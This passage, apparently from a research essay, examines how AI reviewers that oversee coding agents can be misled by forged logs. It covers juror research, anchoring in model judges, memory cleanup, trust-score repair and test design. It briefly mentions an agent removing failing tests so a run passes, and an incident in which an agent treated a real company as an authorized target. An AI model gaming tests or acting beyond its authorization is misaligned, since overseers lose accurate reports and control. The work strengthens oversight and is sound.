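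Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four additions to the judge's instruction. Jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, wrote advice to help future jurors do so, read the judge's explanation of why the evidence was unhelpful, or read a closing speech in which the defense lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning it. In the first experiment, 322 people read about a fatal shooting in a bar and learned of the defendant's old conviction. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the 16 possible combinations. Only the combination of all four additions had a statistically significant effect, with not-guilty votes rising from 48% to 60%. But they tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests, and 15 independent tests have about a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive.

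The second experiment compared four groups, with 624 people in all:

| What the jurors read | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and all four additions | 37.2% |

The groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.37), and the difference between the last two is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049). More importantly, the old conviction hardly affected verdicts, so the additions had almost no influence to remove. Jurors who received all four additions convicted less often than jurors who had never heard of the conviction. The additions seem to have pushed jurors toward acquittal rather than back to neutral, perhaps because the lawyer also told them in the speech that the state's case was weak. A remedy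 that makes a reviewer less suspicious of an agent could likewise leave the reviewer more lenient than one who never saw the rejected evidence.

Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that instructions to disregard evidence probably work, though imperfectly, while many lawyers think they are useless. He points out that judges ask jurors to disregard evidence, which is much easier than forgetting it. He lists 33 published experiments, whose results vary widely, and finds design flaws that make instructions look less effective than they are. Most of the experiments left out deliberation, which seems to help because jurors remind each other to set the evidence aside. One experiment told jurors to use an earlier conviction only to help decide who had robbed the bank, which allows the inference the law is trying to prevent.

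Some experiments also compared instructed jurors with jurors who had never heard the evidence. Sklansky objects that this tests whether an instruction works perfectly, not whether it works at all. His objection is reasonable for courts, but an overseer measuring leakage needs the stricter comparison.

A legal brief reproduced in *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* misuses Sklansky's article. It quotes his opening statement that these instructions "do not work" to support its case, but Sklansky is describing a view he goes on to reject.

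Even Sklansky accepts that some evidence is especially hard to put aside. The US Supreme Court does not trust juries to ignore a confession that a judge later rules inadmissible, and in a 1997 experiment on Sklansky's list, jurors told to disregard a confession used it anyway. The second excerpt, in which the agent notes that the run will pass only without the failing tests, reads like a confession. If it turns out to be forged, a human reviewer who has read it should probably hand the case to someone who has not.

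In a 1994 experiment on the same list, jurors who deliberated changed their verdicts after an instruction but not their private beliefs about guilt. That may be good enough for one trial, but it's more of a problem for a reviewer that will judge the same agent next week. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) cites a 1994 paper by Johnson and Seifert on the continued influence effect, which is what psychologists call the lasting effect of corrected misinformation on later inferences.

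### Telling a model to ignore it

The easiest remedy is to add a line to the AI reviewer's instructions saying that the excerpt is forged and should not count. Experiments with similar instructions have had mixed results.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision and that an earlier attempt had received a low score. The score was a random number, but the models could not know that. Seven of the eight gave lower ratings with the note, by up to 0.7 points. The researchers then tested a warning to disregard such notes, using GPT-4.1 and a single text. The note lowered the rating by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. With the warning, it no longer mattered whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9, so the model seems to have ignored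 the number but still marked the text down for having been scored and revised.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. On 219 messages, a note giving a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the note, though the sample was too small to rule out a loss of about five points.

Other findings are also mixed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which instructions did not reliably help code auditors recover from false assurances that code was safe, and another in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models that could solve a mathematics problem on their own still struggled to correct a false equation in the question, even when explicitly instructed to.

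Models can also discard too much. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) asked ten models to pick the candidate with priority or, if no one had priority, the highest scorer. If B has both priority and the highest score, B is still the right choice after the user withdraws the statement that B has priority. The models had all answered correctly before the withdrawal, but afterwards they chose B only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal did change the right answer, they were correct 93.1% of the time. They had apparently learned to drop a conclusion when one reason for it was withdrawn, even if another reason still supported it.

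Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 points on average across four kinds of task. The largest of the ten models has 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may well do better. A reviewer told to disregard the log might likewise abandon the conclusion that the deletion happened, even though its truth maintenance table lists the repository's history as separate support.

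### Deleting it from the context

The company could instead delete the excerpt from the reviewer's context, the text that the model works from. But by then the reviewer has usually written something based on the excerpt. If its notes contain the sentence "the agent removed three failing tests", that sentence remains after the deletion, and later readers can't see that it came from an unsigned file, which can make a bad conclusion harder to challenge.

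Some of the influence may also survive in stored intermediate results, which people can't read. A language model keeps these results for text it has already processed to save time, and the results for later words partly reflect earlier ones. Park and colleagues point out that the results stored for a model's first answer may contain information from the evidence it had read. If software removes that evidence but reuses the stored results for everything after it, the evidence can still affect the judgment. *PLACEMEM* (2026), a design for agent memory, therefore invalidates saved computation along with summaries and indexes when a fact changes.

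Long-term memory has the same problem on a larger scale. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted or corrected items in the memories of AI agents, or changed the tools they relied on, and then checked what was left. In six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still usable, including summaries and saved procedures derived from the original item. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of the later actions in the test still used invalid information. These systems were not designed to trace what came from a deleted source, so the figures describe ordinary practice rather than failed attempts at cleanup.

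### Going back to before it arrived

Developers can restore a reviewer model to its state before it saw the rejected evidence, which no court can do with a juror. If the excerpt arrived at 14:02, the software loads the model's saved state from 14:01, gives it everything legitimate that arrived later, and asks for a new judgment. This copy has never seen the excerpt, so it doesn't have to ignore it.

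Kapetanovic and colleagues did not rerun any judges in this way, but a restored model is in the same position as one that never received the misleading note. In the sorting task, accuracy was almost 8 points higher without the note. They conclude that leaving out irrelevant notes is the most direct safeguard where the workflow allows it.

A rerun can still go wrong. If a colleague wrote at 13:55 that a damning log was on its way, starting from the 14:01 state is too late because that state already includes the message. The software should replay saved results from the repository instead of querying it again, because the repository may have changed. It also has to leave out everything derived from the excerpt. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single rerun may clear the agent by chance. Several reruns would show how consistent the new verdict is.

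The last remedy is to replace the reviewer. With people this is often the only thorough remedy, as when a judge declares a mistrial and a new jury hears the case. For AI, giving a clean file to a fresh copy of the same model is practically the same as a rerun. A different model has its own standards, so if the verdict changes, nobody can tell whether the missing excerpt or the new model caused the change. Replacement makes most sense when the reviewer is a person, or when nobody saved a state from before the reviewer saw the excerpt.

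A new reviewer is less likely to correct an old reviewer's mistakes if it sees the old reviewer's conclusions. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a set of 222 messages that an older classifier had labeled incorrectly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it could. The company should therefore give the new reviewer the original records and not the old reviewer's summary.

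These results favor rerunning the judgment where possible. If a minor case doesn't justify a rerun, an instruction that explains why the excerpt was rejected is better than silently deleting it. Either way, someone has to find everything else the excerpt affected.

### Finding what the forged log touched

Suppose that a scoring program read the reviewer's summary, missed the word "unverified", and gave the run a mark of 0. This lowered the agent's trust score from 80 to 64. The company automatically opens an inquiry into an agent's earlier work when its score falls below 70, so it opened one. If every record lists what it came from, the damage is easy to trace:

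| Record | Came from | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the case | The excerpt, the repository's history, a rerun of the tests | Rewrite it without the excerpt |
| Suspension of merge rights | The excerpt | Lift it and record the lost time |
| Mark of 0 for the run | The summary | Cancel it until there is a new judgment |
| Trust score | The mark of 0, marks from other reviews | Recalculate it |
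| Second inquiry | The trust score | Stop it, or find another reason for it |
| Result of rerunning the tests | The agent's code | Keep it |

The software starts from the excerpt and finds the records that list it as a source, which are the summary and the suspension. It then finds the records that list those as sources, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. A search for the excerpt's wording would have found the summary but missed the trust score, which is only a number, and the inquiry, which may never mention tests.

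Zhao and colleagues propose a procedure in which the software takes every affected record out of use before it repairs any of them. Otherwise, the scoring program could read the old summary while the reviewer is still writing the new one. The software then rebuilds the records from the remaining support and checks each one. A record can return to use only after the records it depends on have returned.

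Some records may not be worth rebuilding. The procedure gives each record a value w and a cost c, and chooses the set with the highest total of w − λc, where λ sets the weight given to cost. With λ at 0.3, as in the main experiments, a summary with w = 1 and c = 4 scores −0.2, so on its own the software would leave it out. But if a trust score with w = 5 and c = 2 can't be completed without the summary, the software rebuilds both, because the trust score's 4.4 brings the total to 4.2.

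With a complete record of which items were derived from which, this procedure left no invalid items in use, which follows from its design. Rebuilding was much harder. In a store of tool-use records, the software rebuilt 45.1% of the candidates after corrections and 22.4% after deletions. In a second benchmark, it rebuilt only 5.1% after deletions, because most of the derived items needed the deleted source. A company that keeps the original repository records and test results will have more to rebuild from than one that keeps only summaries.

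*MemTX* (2026) repairs each kind of record differently. It revokes beliefs, quarantines summaries until software can rebuild them, and reverses actions where possible. It records the effects of irreversible actions as permanent. For instance, the reviewer can restore the agent's merge rights but can't undo the two days its users spent waiting for approvals.

### Recalculating the trust score

Resetting the trust score to 80 or adding back the lost 16 points can each give the wrong score. Suppose each review moves the score a fifth of the way toward that review's mark, and the agent has had two perfect reviews since the forged log arrived.

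| | Before | After the mark of 0 | After the first 100 | After the second 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 80 | 64 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Without the forged log | 80 | (none) | 84 | 87.2 |

The correct score is 87.2. Restoring the old value gives 80 and discards two good reviews, while adding 16 points to the current score gives 93. The software has to keep the marks so that it can recalculate the score from them.

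The inquiry is harder to deal with. Suppose it has already found that the agent skipped a required security scan two weeks ago, and the company's signed records confirm this. The forgery led to the finding but isn't the evidence for it. The reviewer should keep the finding because its aim is accuracy, whereas courts sometimes exclude true evidence of this kind to discourage illegal searches. But the company didn't search any other agent's work this closely, and it might have found skipped scans there too. The reviewer shouldn't use the finding to rank this agent below the others until it has checked some of them as well.

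### What the records miss

*MemTX* can repair what was derived from the excerpt only if someone recorded the connection correctly. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that systems that condense their memories into summaries can destroy the links a later cleanup would need. If the reviewer merges notes on 30 cases into one paragraph about the agent's character, the company may have to discard the whole paragraph to be sure of removing one log's influence.

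Software can record everything a model read before it wrote something, but *MemShift* (2026) found that such a list only approximates what the result depends on. The reviewer may have opened 40 files but used only three. Treating all 40 as sources is safer, but a single forged file then takes a lot of sound work out of use.

A note can also become dangerous even if it was accurate when written and did not draw on the excerpt's contents. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) studies memories that are correct until something else changes. For example, during the suspension, another reviewer might have noted that the agent's changes need no automatic scan because a person approves each one. That note stops being true once the company lifts the suspension. It therefore needs a link to the suspension, so that lifting the suspension triggers a check of the note.

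### Why keep a forged log?

The company should keep a copy of the excerpt rather than permanently delete it. It will need the copy if the agent's developer asks why the agent lost its merge rights, or if someone later discovers that the excerpt wasn't forged. The excerpt no longer counts against the agent, but it shows that somebody tried to frame the agent, and it makes the sender's other excerpt much less credible.

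Any retained copy of rejected evidence has to stay where ordinary searches can't reach it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that never alters old versions of a memory. Movable tags show which version is current, and normal searches skip rejected versions unless someone asks for them. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a revoked item should have no authority over current actions and should be used only for audits and historical questions.

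The register should keep the file's hash too, so that software can recognize the forgery if someone sends it again. Since any edit changes the hash, the software should also compare the text of new logs with known fakes.

The wording of the entry needs care. "Forged; does not count for or against the agent" is accurate. "No evidence of misconduct on file" may also be true, but a later reviewer could take it as a finding of innocence, when removing the excerpt only returns the chance of misconduct to 5%, not to zero. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes a similar effect in models checking whether documents were still in force. The models caught fewer problems when a line truthfully said that no replacement was on record.

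### When the log was genuine after all

Now suppose that the server's original matches the excerpt, so the reviewer has spent a week doubting a genuine log. Changing the log's status to "authentic" doesn't undo the effects of that doubt. The reviewer may have approved the agent's code because the excerpt didn't yet count as evidence, and may have marked the sender as unreliable. The register should give the doubt its own entry, which reviewers can cite as a source for later decisions, so that the software can trace those decisions just as it traces the effects of a forgery. If the company has already shipped the code, it can't take back the approval, but it can review the code again.

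Once the log excerpt is confirmed, it should count as much as it would have if nobody had doubted it. The chance of misconduct is then 95%, the figure for the genuine branch. A reviewer could overestimate this chance by treating the confirmed log as new evidence and updating from the earlier estimate of 41%. A deletion in a genuine log multiplies the odds of misconduct by 361, which would raise 41% to 99.6%. But the 41% already includes part of the log's weight, so this update would count the same evidence twice.

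Old doubts can also remain in the text the reviewer reads. If an irrelevant low score can lower a model's ratings, a leftover remark that a log is "possibly fake" might make the reviewer discount the log even after it is known to be real. The safest course is again to give a fresh copy of the reviewer the log and its current status, without the earlier speculation.

A reviewer may release only part of an item. For example, the original could match every line of the excerpt except the last, which tells the reader to revoke the agent's access. The reviewer should then release the matching lines, withdraw the added one, and find out who added it.

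## Measuring how far models discount doubtful material

The procedures described so far assume that the reviewer can read a doubtful log and give it roughly the weight it deserves. Experiments can test this directly, and the results so far aren't very reassuring, although the worst come from very small models.

### What a test has to measure

Suppose a reviewer estimates the chance of misconduct at 5% without the excerpt, 41% with it, and 14% after learning that it was forged. The excerpt originally raised the estimate by 36 points, and the 9 points that remain are leakage. Recovery after withdrawal is the share of the original increase that has disappeared, here 27 of 36 points, or 75%.

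A test should also vary what the reviewer is told about a source's reliability, to see whether its estimate changes by the right amount. It should check that the reviewer gives a log confirmed late as much weight as one nobody ever doubted. It should also count how often the reviewer needlessly doubts sound evidence, either by ignoring it or by refusing to decide on it.

If any of these is left out, a bad reviewer can pass. A reviewer could avoid leakage entirely by ignoring every log, or make perfect use of the released logs by believing every log.

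### How much a hint should count

Researchers often measure such effects in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Take a four-choice question and a source that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. The source names answer C. If C is correct, the chance of that was r. If C is wrong, it was (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds of C should shift by

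ln(3r / (1 − r))

A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so the shift is 0. At 70% the shift is +1.95, which multiplies the odds by 7. At 10% it is −1.10, because when a source does worse than guessing, its naming an answer is evidence against that answer. The shift doesn't depend on how likely C seemed beforehand.

For questions with two possible answers, *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) uses a simpler rule as a benchmark. A model should switch to a source's answer only if the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. If a reviewer is 80% sure that an agent was honest, and a source that is right 70% of the time says it wasn't, the reviewer should lower its confidence to 63% and keep its answer.

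### A professor, a friend and a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured these shifts in three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B). For each model they chose 800 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and one answer per question to hint at, correct or not. They chose the pairs so that the model's own probability for the hinted answer ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 1.

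The hint was a single sentence, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)", followed by a request for the model's opinion. Other versions attributed the hint to a professor or a friend. The models reasoned at length before answering. The researchers collected 500 answers per question and condition from Qwen and Gemma, and 200 from SmolLM3, to compare whole distributions of answers.

The dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the hinted answer by an average of 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by about 11 and 8. The friend's effect was almost the same, and the professor's was larger, at 3.86 and 3.42. So the models responded to who was speaking, but they gave a lot of weight even to a dog's opinion.

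The average shift was about the same size whether the model had started at 10% or at 90%, and the other three answers stayed in roughly the same proportions. But the shift varied a lot between questions. When the dog swayed the model on a question, the friend usually did too, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. Susceptibility therefore seems to depend partly on the question, and a test with only a few questions could easily give a misleading average.

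### Sources declared inaccurate, malicious or untrusted

To compare the models with the benchmark, Guo and colleagues told Qwen and Gemma that an independent predictor was right a certain percentage of the time and otherwise chose at random among the wrong answers. They used 200 question-answer pairs per model and nine percentages, seven of which appear here:

| Declared accuracy | Benchmark shift | Qwen | Gemma |
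|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

The researchers didn't test 70% or 10%, but judging by the neighboring rows, Qwen would probably move too far at 70% and Gemma not quite far enough. At 10%, both would probably move in the wrong direction. Even when the predictor was supposedly never right, Qwen chose the predictor's answer 79% of the time, compared with 49% without a hint.

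The benchmark rises by 5.89 between 5% and 95%. Qwen's shift rose by 1.46, about a quarter as much, and Gemma's rose by 0.40, or 7% as much. Qwen matches the benchmark almost exactly at 95%, but only by coincidence, so a test that used only that figure would have made it look well calibrated.

The benchmark assumes that the model treats the stated accuracy as true. A model that didn't might reasonably shift less than the formula requires, but that doesn't explain large positive shifts for a predictor described as nearly always wrong. The models were also able to move away from an answer, since the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma when the professor thought the answer was *not* X.

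Plain words worked better than percentages. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was only about +0.44 in both models. That is still enough to move a model from 50% to 61%, when the shift should have been zero or negative.

The test closest to the log excerpt placed hints inside a passage that the prompt described as retrieved from an outside web page. In one version, a sentence before the passage warned that it was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. This warning removed only about half of the hints' influence. In Qwen, the effect of the professor's hint fell from 3.67 to 1.71 and the dog's from 2.01 to 0.99. In Gemma, the professor's fell from 3.60 to 2.06 and the dog's from 3.18 to 1.63.

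Harmless hints can also help find the cases where a reviewer is weakest. Among questions where the hint was wrong, the researchers selected the 20% on which a friend's hint had moved Qwen most. The malicious hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by 19 percentage points on those questions, compared with 6 on a random selection. A company could use harmless hints this way to decide which kinds of cases need a second reviewer.

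### Do frontier models do better?

These three models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, too small to be realistic choices for overseeing a coding agent in late 2026. Guo and colleagues used them because collecting hundreds of reasoned answers to every question is expensive. They also ran a small training experiment on how the habit might arise, but they leave open whether large models follow the same pattern. Frontier models don't seem to have been measured in as much detail yet, though some less direct measurements exist.

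Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, used Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the players who are secretly wolves. From 200 games played by AI models, they took 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another. A model in the position of a villager rated both players before the message and then reported how far the message had shifted its view, on a scale from −3 (toward villager) to +3 (toward wolf).

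The main study covered 40 setups of open models with up to 120 billion parameters. A smaller follow-up tested six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the average change in suspicion of the accused player when the accuser really was a wolf:

| Models | Accuser trusted | Accuser distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Open, 4 billion parameters or fewer | +0.72 | +0.30 |
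| Open, 30 billion or more | +1.00 | −0.12 |
| Six closed models | +0.81 | −0.62 |

Models of every size gave less weight to accusers they distrusted, but the smallest ones still moved toward the accusation, while the frontier models moved clearly against it. Yang and colleagues treat the high figures for trusted wolves as credulity. That seems a little harsh, because the model's mistake was deciding to trust the wolf, and after that it can't be expected to react differently to that player's accusations.

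The −0.62 points to a different problem for log review. In Werewolf, it makes sense to become less suspicious of someone a wolf accuses, since wolves know who the other wolves are. But a forged log usually gives no information about the agent, so a reviewer should return to 5% and not go below it. A model that carried the Werewolf habit into log review would clear agents because someone had tried to frame them.

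Larger models may also be no better at judging how firmly to hold an estimate. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but another head should move the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models evidence about a coin, then added new tosses to see how far each model's estimate moved. They used these changes to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence counted for.

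For a perfect reasoner, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones, whether it sees the full sequence or only the totals. For the nine models, the old tosses were worth between 20 and 53 new ones when shown as a sequence, and between 9 and 151 when shown as totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the old tosses were worth between 58 and 67 new ones in either form.

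When one model passes a 41% estimate to another in a reviewer's summary notes, new evidence may shift that estimate much more or much less than it would shift the same estimate based on the full file. Including the counts or the branches in the notes seems to help, but checking whether it has requires a test that adds new evidence.

### A document against the model's own knowledge

A reviewer often has some idea of the answer before reading a document that contradicts it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a certain figure and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable and from famous to obscure.

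Over about 670,000 trials, the site's reliability made almost no difference. Comparing the same claim from two sites, models moved further for the more reliable one in 51% or 52% of cases, where chance is 50%. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, though both effects were tiny. The trials ended as follows:

| First answer | After the claim | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
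| Right | Gave it up | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved toward the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |
| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% |

Models that started with the right answer abandoned it more than a fifth of the time. Most of the claims were false by design, so the number of moves away from the truth is weaker evidence against the models than it looks.

GPT-5, the newest model in the study, kept its correct answers 92% of the time and was the best at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, but it was no better than the others at favoring reliable sites. Newer and larger models in the study did better on everything except favoring reliable sources, which suggests that they were judging whether a claim was plausible and mostly ignoring who made it. This would be dangerous in a model that reviews logs, since a competent forger will make the log plausible. GPT-5 is more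 than a year old, so current models may have improved.

The models could judge the reliability of sources better than their initial updates reflected. When the researchers had them rate each site's reliability before answering again, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an index built from several expert rating systems. Their updates then followed their own ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.46. Asking a reviewer to write down how far it trusts the sender before it revises its estimate takes little effort and is probably worth doing. Telling models to combine the evidence in a Bayesian way made their updates depend more on the source, but it also made them abandon more correct answers.

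### When the model may answer "unknown"

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, tested whether letting a model abstain makes its other answers more accurate. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judged each option of 1,000 medical questions separately, either as true or false or with "unknown" as a third choice. These are GPT-5.5's results:

| Evidence | Right when forced to choose | Options it answered | Right when it answered |
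|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 88.9% | 97.9% | 89.7% |
| A supplied chain of medical facts | 95.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |

GPT-5.5 rarely abstained, and abstaining improved its accuracy on the remaining questions by less than a percentage point. Comparing its run without supplied facts to its run with them gives an estimate of how much needless doubt hurt its results. Working from its own knowledge, it answered "unknown" about 84 times out of 3,996, and roughly half of those replaced answers that would have been wrong. With the supplied facts, it answered "unknown" about 128 times, which resulted in about 108 fewer right answers and only 20 fewer wrong ones. Some of that caution was appropriate, because the prompt told it to use only the supplied facts, which may not have covered every option.

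An "unknown" answer was much more useful as a reason to look something up. In a second experiment, the model wrote out its reasoning and judged each option against it. Whenever it answered "unknown", software fetched definitions from a standard medical vocabulary and the model judged all the options for that question again. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, and almost no "unknown" answers remained. This fits the earlier advice to record, with each suspended item, the check that would settle it.

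### True statements and an unsupported conclusion

A reviewer can also draw a false conclusion from statements that are all true. For example, delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers together make it easy to think an airport has closed, even though they don't establish that it has.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumors from six news events in 2014 and 2015, such as the Sydney café siege and the Germanwings crash. For each rumor, a model read a set of social media posts that were individually true but did not establish the rumor. The model gave its own interpretation of the posts before seeing the rumor, then said whether the posts supported the rumor. Each model did this five times per rumor.

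Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumors more than 65% of the time. Acceptance rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. All 14 models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Acceptance fell with each new Claude Haiku model in the study, so current frontier models may well do better, but they are not necessarily immune. Hu and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a Claude agent decided that a real company was part of an authorized security exercise. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target, and its systems were reachable from the exercise network, but neither fact amounted to permission.

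Most of the defences did little:

- **A majority vote** among five copies of a model still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumors, depending on the model family. All five had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.
- **A separate judge model** that saw the posts and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.
- **Step-by-step reasoning** made matters slightly worse in the two small models that the researchers tried it on.

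The most promising defence was a monitor that checked whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. If the posts strongly promoted a claim but none established it, the monitor warned the model, which could also answer "uncertain". On 158 rumors and 80 true claims, this raised the share of correct decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points across four models.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because refusing to accept a rumor counted as correct, so a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68% and 77% when the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones, and lower with the real names. The monitor also found direct support for only 39% of the true claims, partly because it checked one post at a time and some conclusions properly rest on several. A reviewer can usefully ask the same question,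 whether any single record directly supports a claim. If no single record shows that the agent hid a failure, the report should state which connection the reviewer supplied.

In the same study, removing the most influential post reversed a model's acceptance of the rumor in about 15% of cases, compared with 5% for a random post. But individual posts had just as much influence in collections that did prove their conclusion. Testers therefore need to know what the evidence supports before they can count a post's influence as leakage.

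### A test using the log

A company can build such a test from the running example. It prepares many case files, each with a coding task, the agent's report and ordinary records, and randomly assigns them to four groups. Files in the first group have no log, only a neutral passage of the same length. In the second and third groups, the reviewer sees a log excerpt with a stated reliability and gives a verdict and a probability. The reviewer then learns that the excerpt was forged in the second group or genuine in the third. Files in the fourth group include a signed log from the start.

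The stated reliability should vary at random between 10%, 40%, 70% and 90%, and the wording needs care. It should give the share of *incriminating* logs from this source that turn out to be genuine. As the earlier example of 2,600 files showed, the share for all logs can be far higher. With the usual figures of 95% if the log is genuine and 5% if it is forged, the correct answers are:

| Measure | What to compare | Correct result |
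|---|---|---|
| Response to stated reliability | Average estimates at 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% | 14%, 41%, 68% and 86% |
| Leakage before the notice | Formal findings of misconduct with an unverified log and with no log | No difference |
| Leakage after withdrawal | The forged log and no log | Both about 5% |
| Correct use after release | The confirmed log and the signed log | Both about 95% |
| Needless doubt | Signed logs on which the reviewer makes no finding | Close to none |

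Researchers can then calculate recovery from the estimates before and after the forgery notice. The no-log group corresponds to jurors who never heard the evidence.

The notice has to come through a channel that the reviewer has good reason to trust. Otherwise the notice is also a suspended item, and the reviewer is right to hesitate over it. In half of the runs, the company should skip the first verdict and ask for one only after the notice. Yang and colleagues point out that showing a model its earlier opinion may anchor it. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the leakage comes from the reviewer's first verdict.

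It also helps to ask the reviewer how likely the log is to be genuine. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) separates whether a model assesses a source at all from how far it then trusts that source. A single final answer doesn't show whether a reviewer never considered the sender or considered the sender and trusted it too much, and these failures need different remedies.

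Some case files should contain independent support for the accusation, such as a repository history that shows the deletion. If a reviewer drops the accusation in these cases when the log turns out to be forged, it has overcorrected.

Finally, the company can check for leakage that the reviewer's estimate doesn't show. After the forgery notice, it gives the forged-log and no-log groups the same mild sign of cheating, one that should double the odds. Both estimates should rise from 5% to about 9.5%. If the forged-log group's estimate rises further, the reviewer is still quicker to suspect cheating, even though its estimate had returned to 5%. This is a real possibility because equal estimates in the coin experiments often shifted by different amounts after the same new evidence.

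### How many cases?

Suppose the reviewer reports misconduct in 5% of the files with no log and 15% of the files whose log was withdrawn, which is a ten-point leakage. The number of files needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 140. If the cases were so ambiguous that the rates were 45% and 55%, it would be about 390, so clear-cut files make for a cheaper test. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 per group.

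Four groups of 140 make 560 files. The 280 with an unverified log would give 70 at each level of stated reliability, which is probably enough to see whether estimates rise with stated reliability as they should. Testing whether leakage is worse for logs initially rated 90% reliable would need more, about 140 withdrawn logs at each level compared.

If the test finds no difference at all between two groups of 140, with both near 5%, the true leakage could still be as much as 5 points. The company could rule out a leakage of 10 points but not a small one.

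Each file has to be a different case. Running one file 140 times gives a precise measurement of that file only, and in the hint experiments susceptibility varied a great deal from one question to the next. Giving each file to two fresh copies of the reviewer, one with the withdrawn log and one without, saves work. If the log changes an innocent verdict to guilty in 12% of files and does the reverse in 2%, about 108 files are enough to detect the ten-point difference.

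## Training models to reason conditionally

Training might make a reviewer better at weighing doubtful evidence, but very little research has tested this directly. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks a model for a judgment under each possibility, waits to learn which one is true, and then scores the judgment for that one. Researchers have trained models on narrower tasks, such as learning more from one source than from another, or ignoring instructions in untrusted text. Their results suggest how a method for training conditional reasoning could work, but the method as a whole is still only a proposal.

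### Learning more from some sources than others

A model can use text in its prompt or absorb it during training, and absorbed text changes how the model responds to everything afterwards. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn which text is worth absorbing.

They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They replaced most of the names with random aliases such as "xyz" and added definitions that linked aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings representing different sources.

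In the first stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions and question-answer pairs. If a definition with the reliable tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. If a definition with the unreliable tag linked abc to Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates. The second stage contained only new definitions. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

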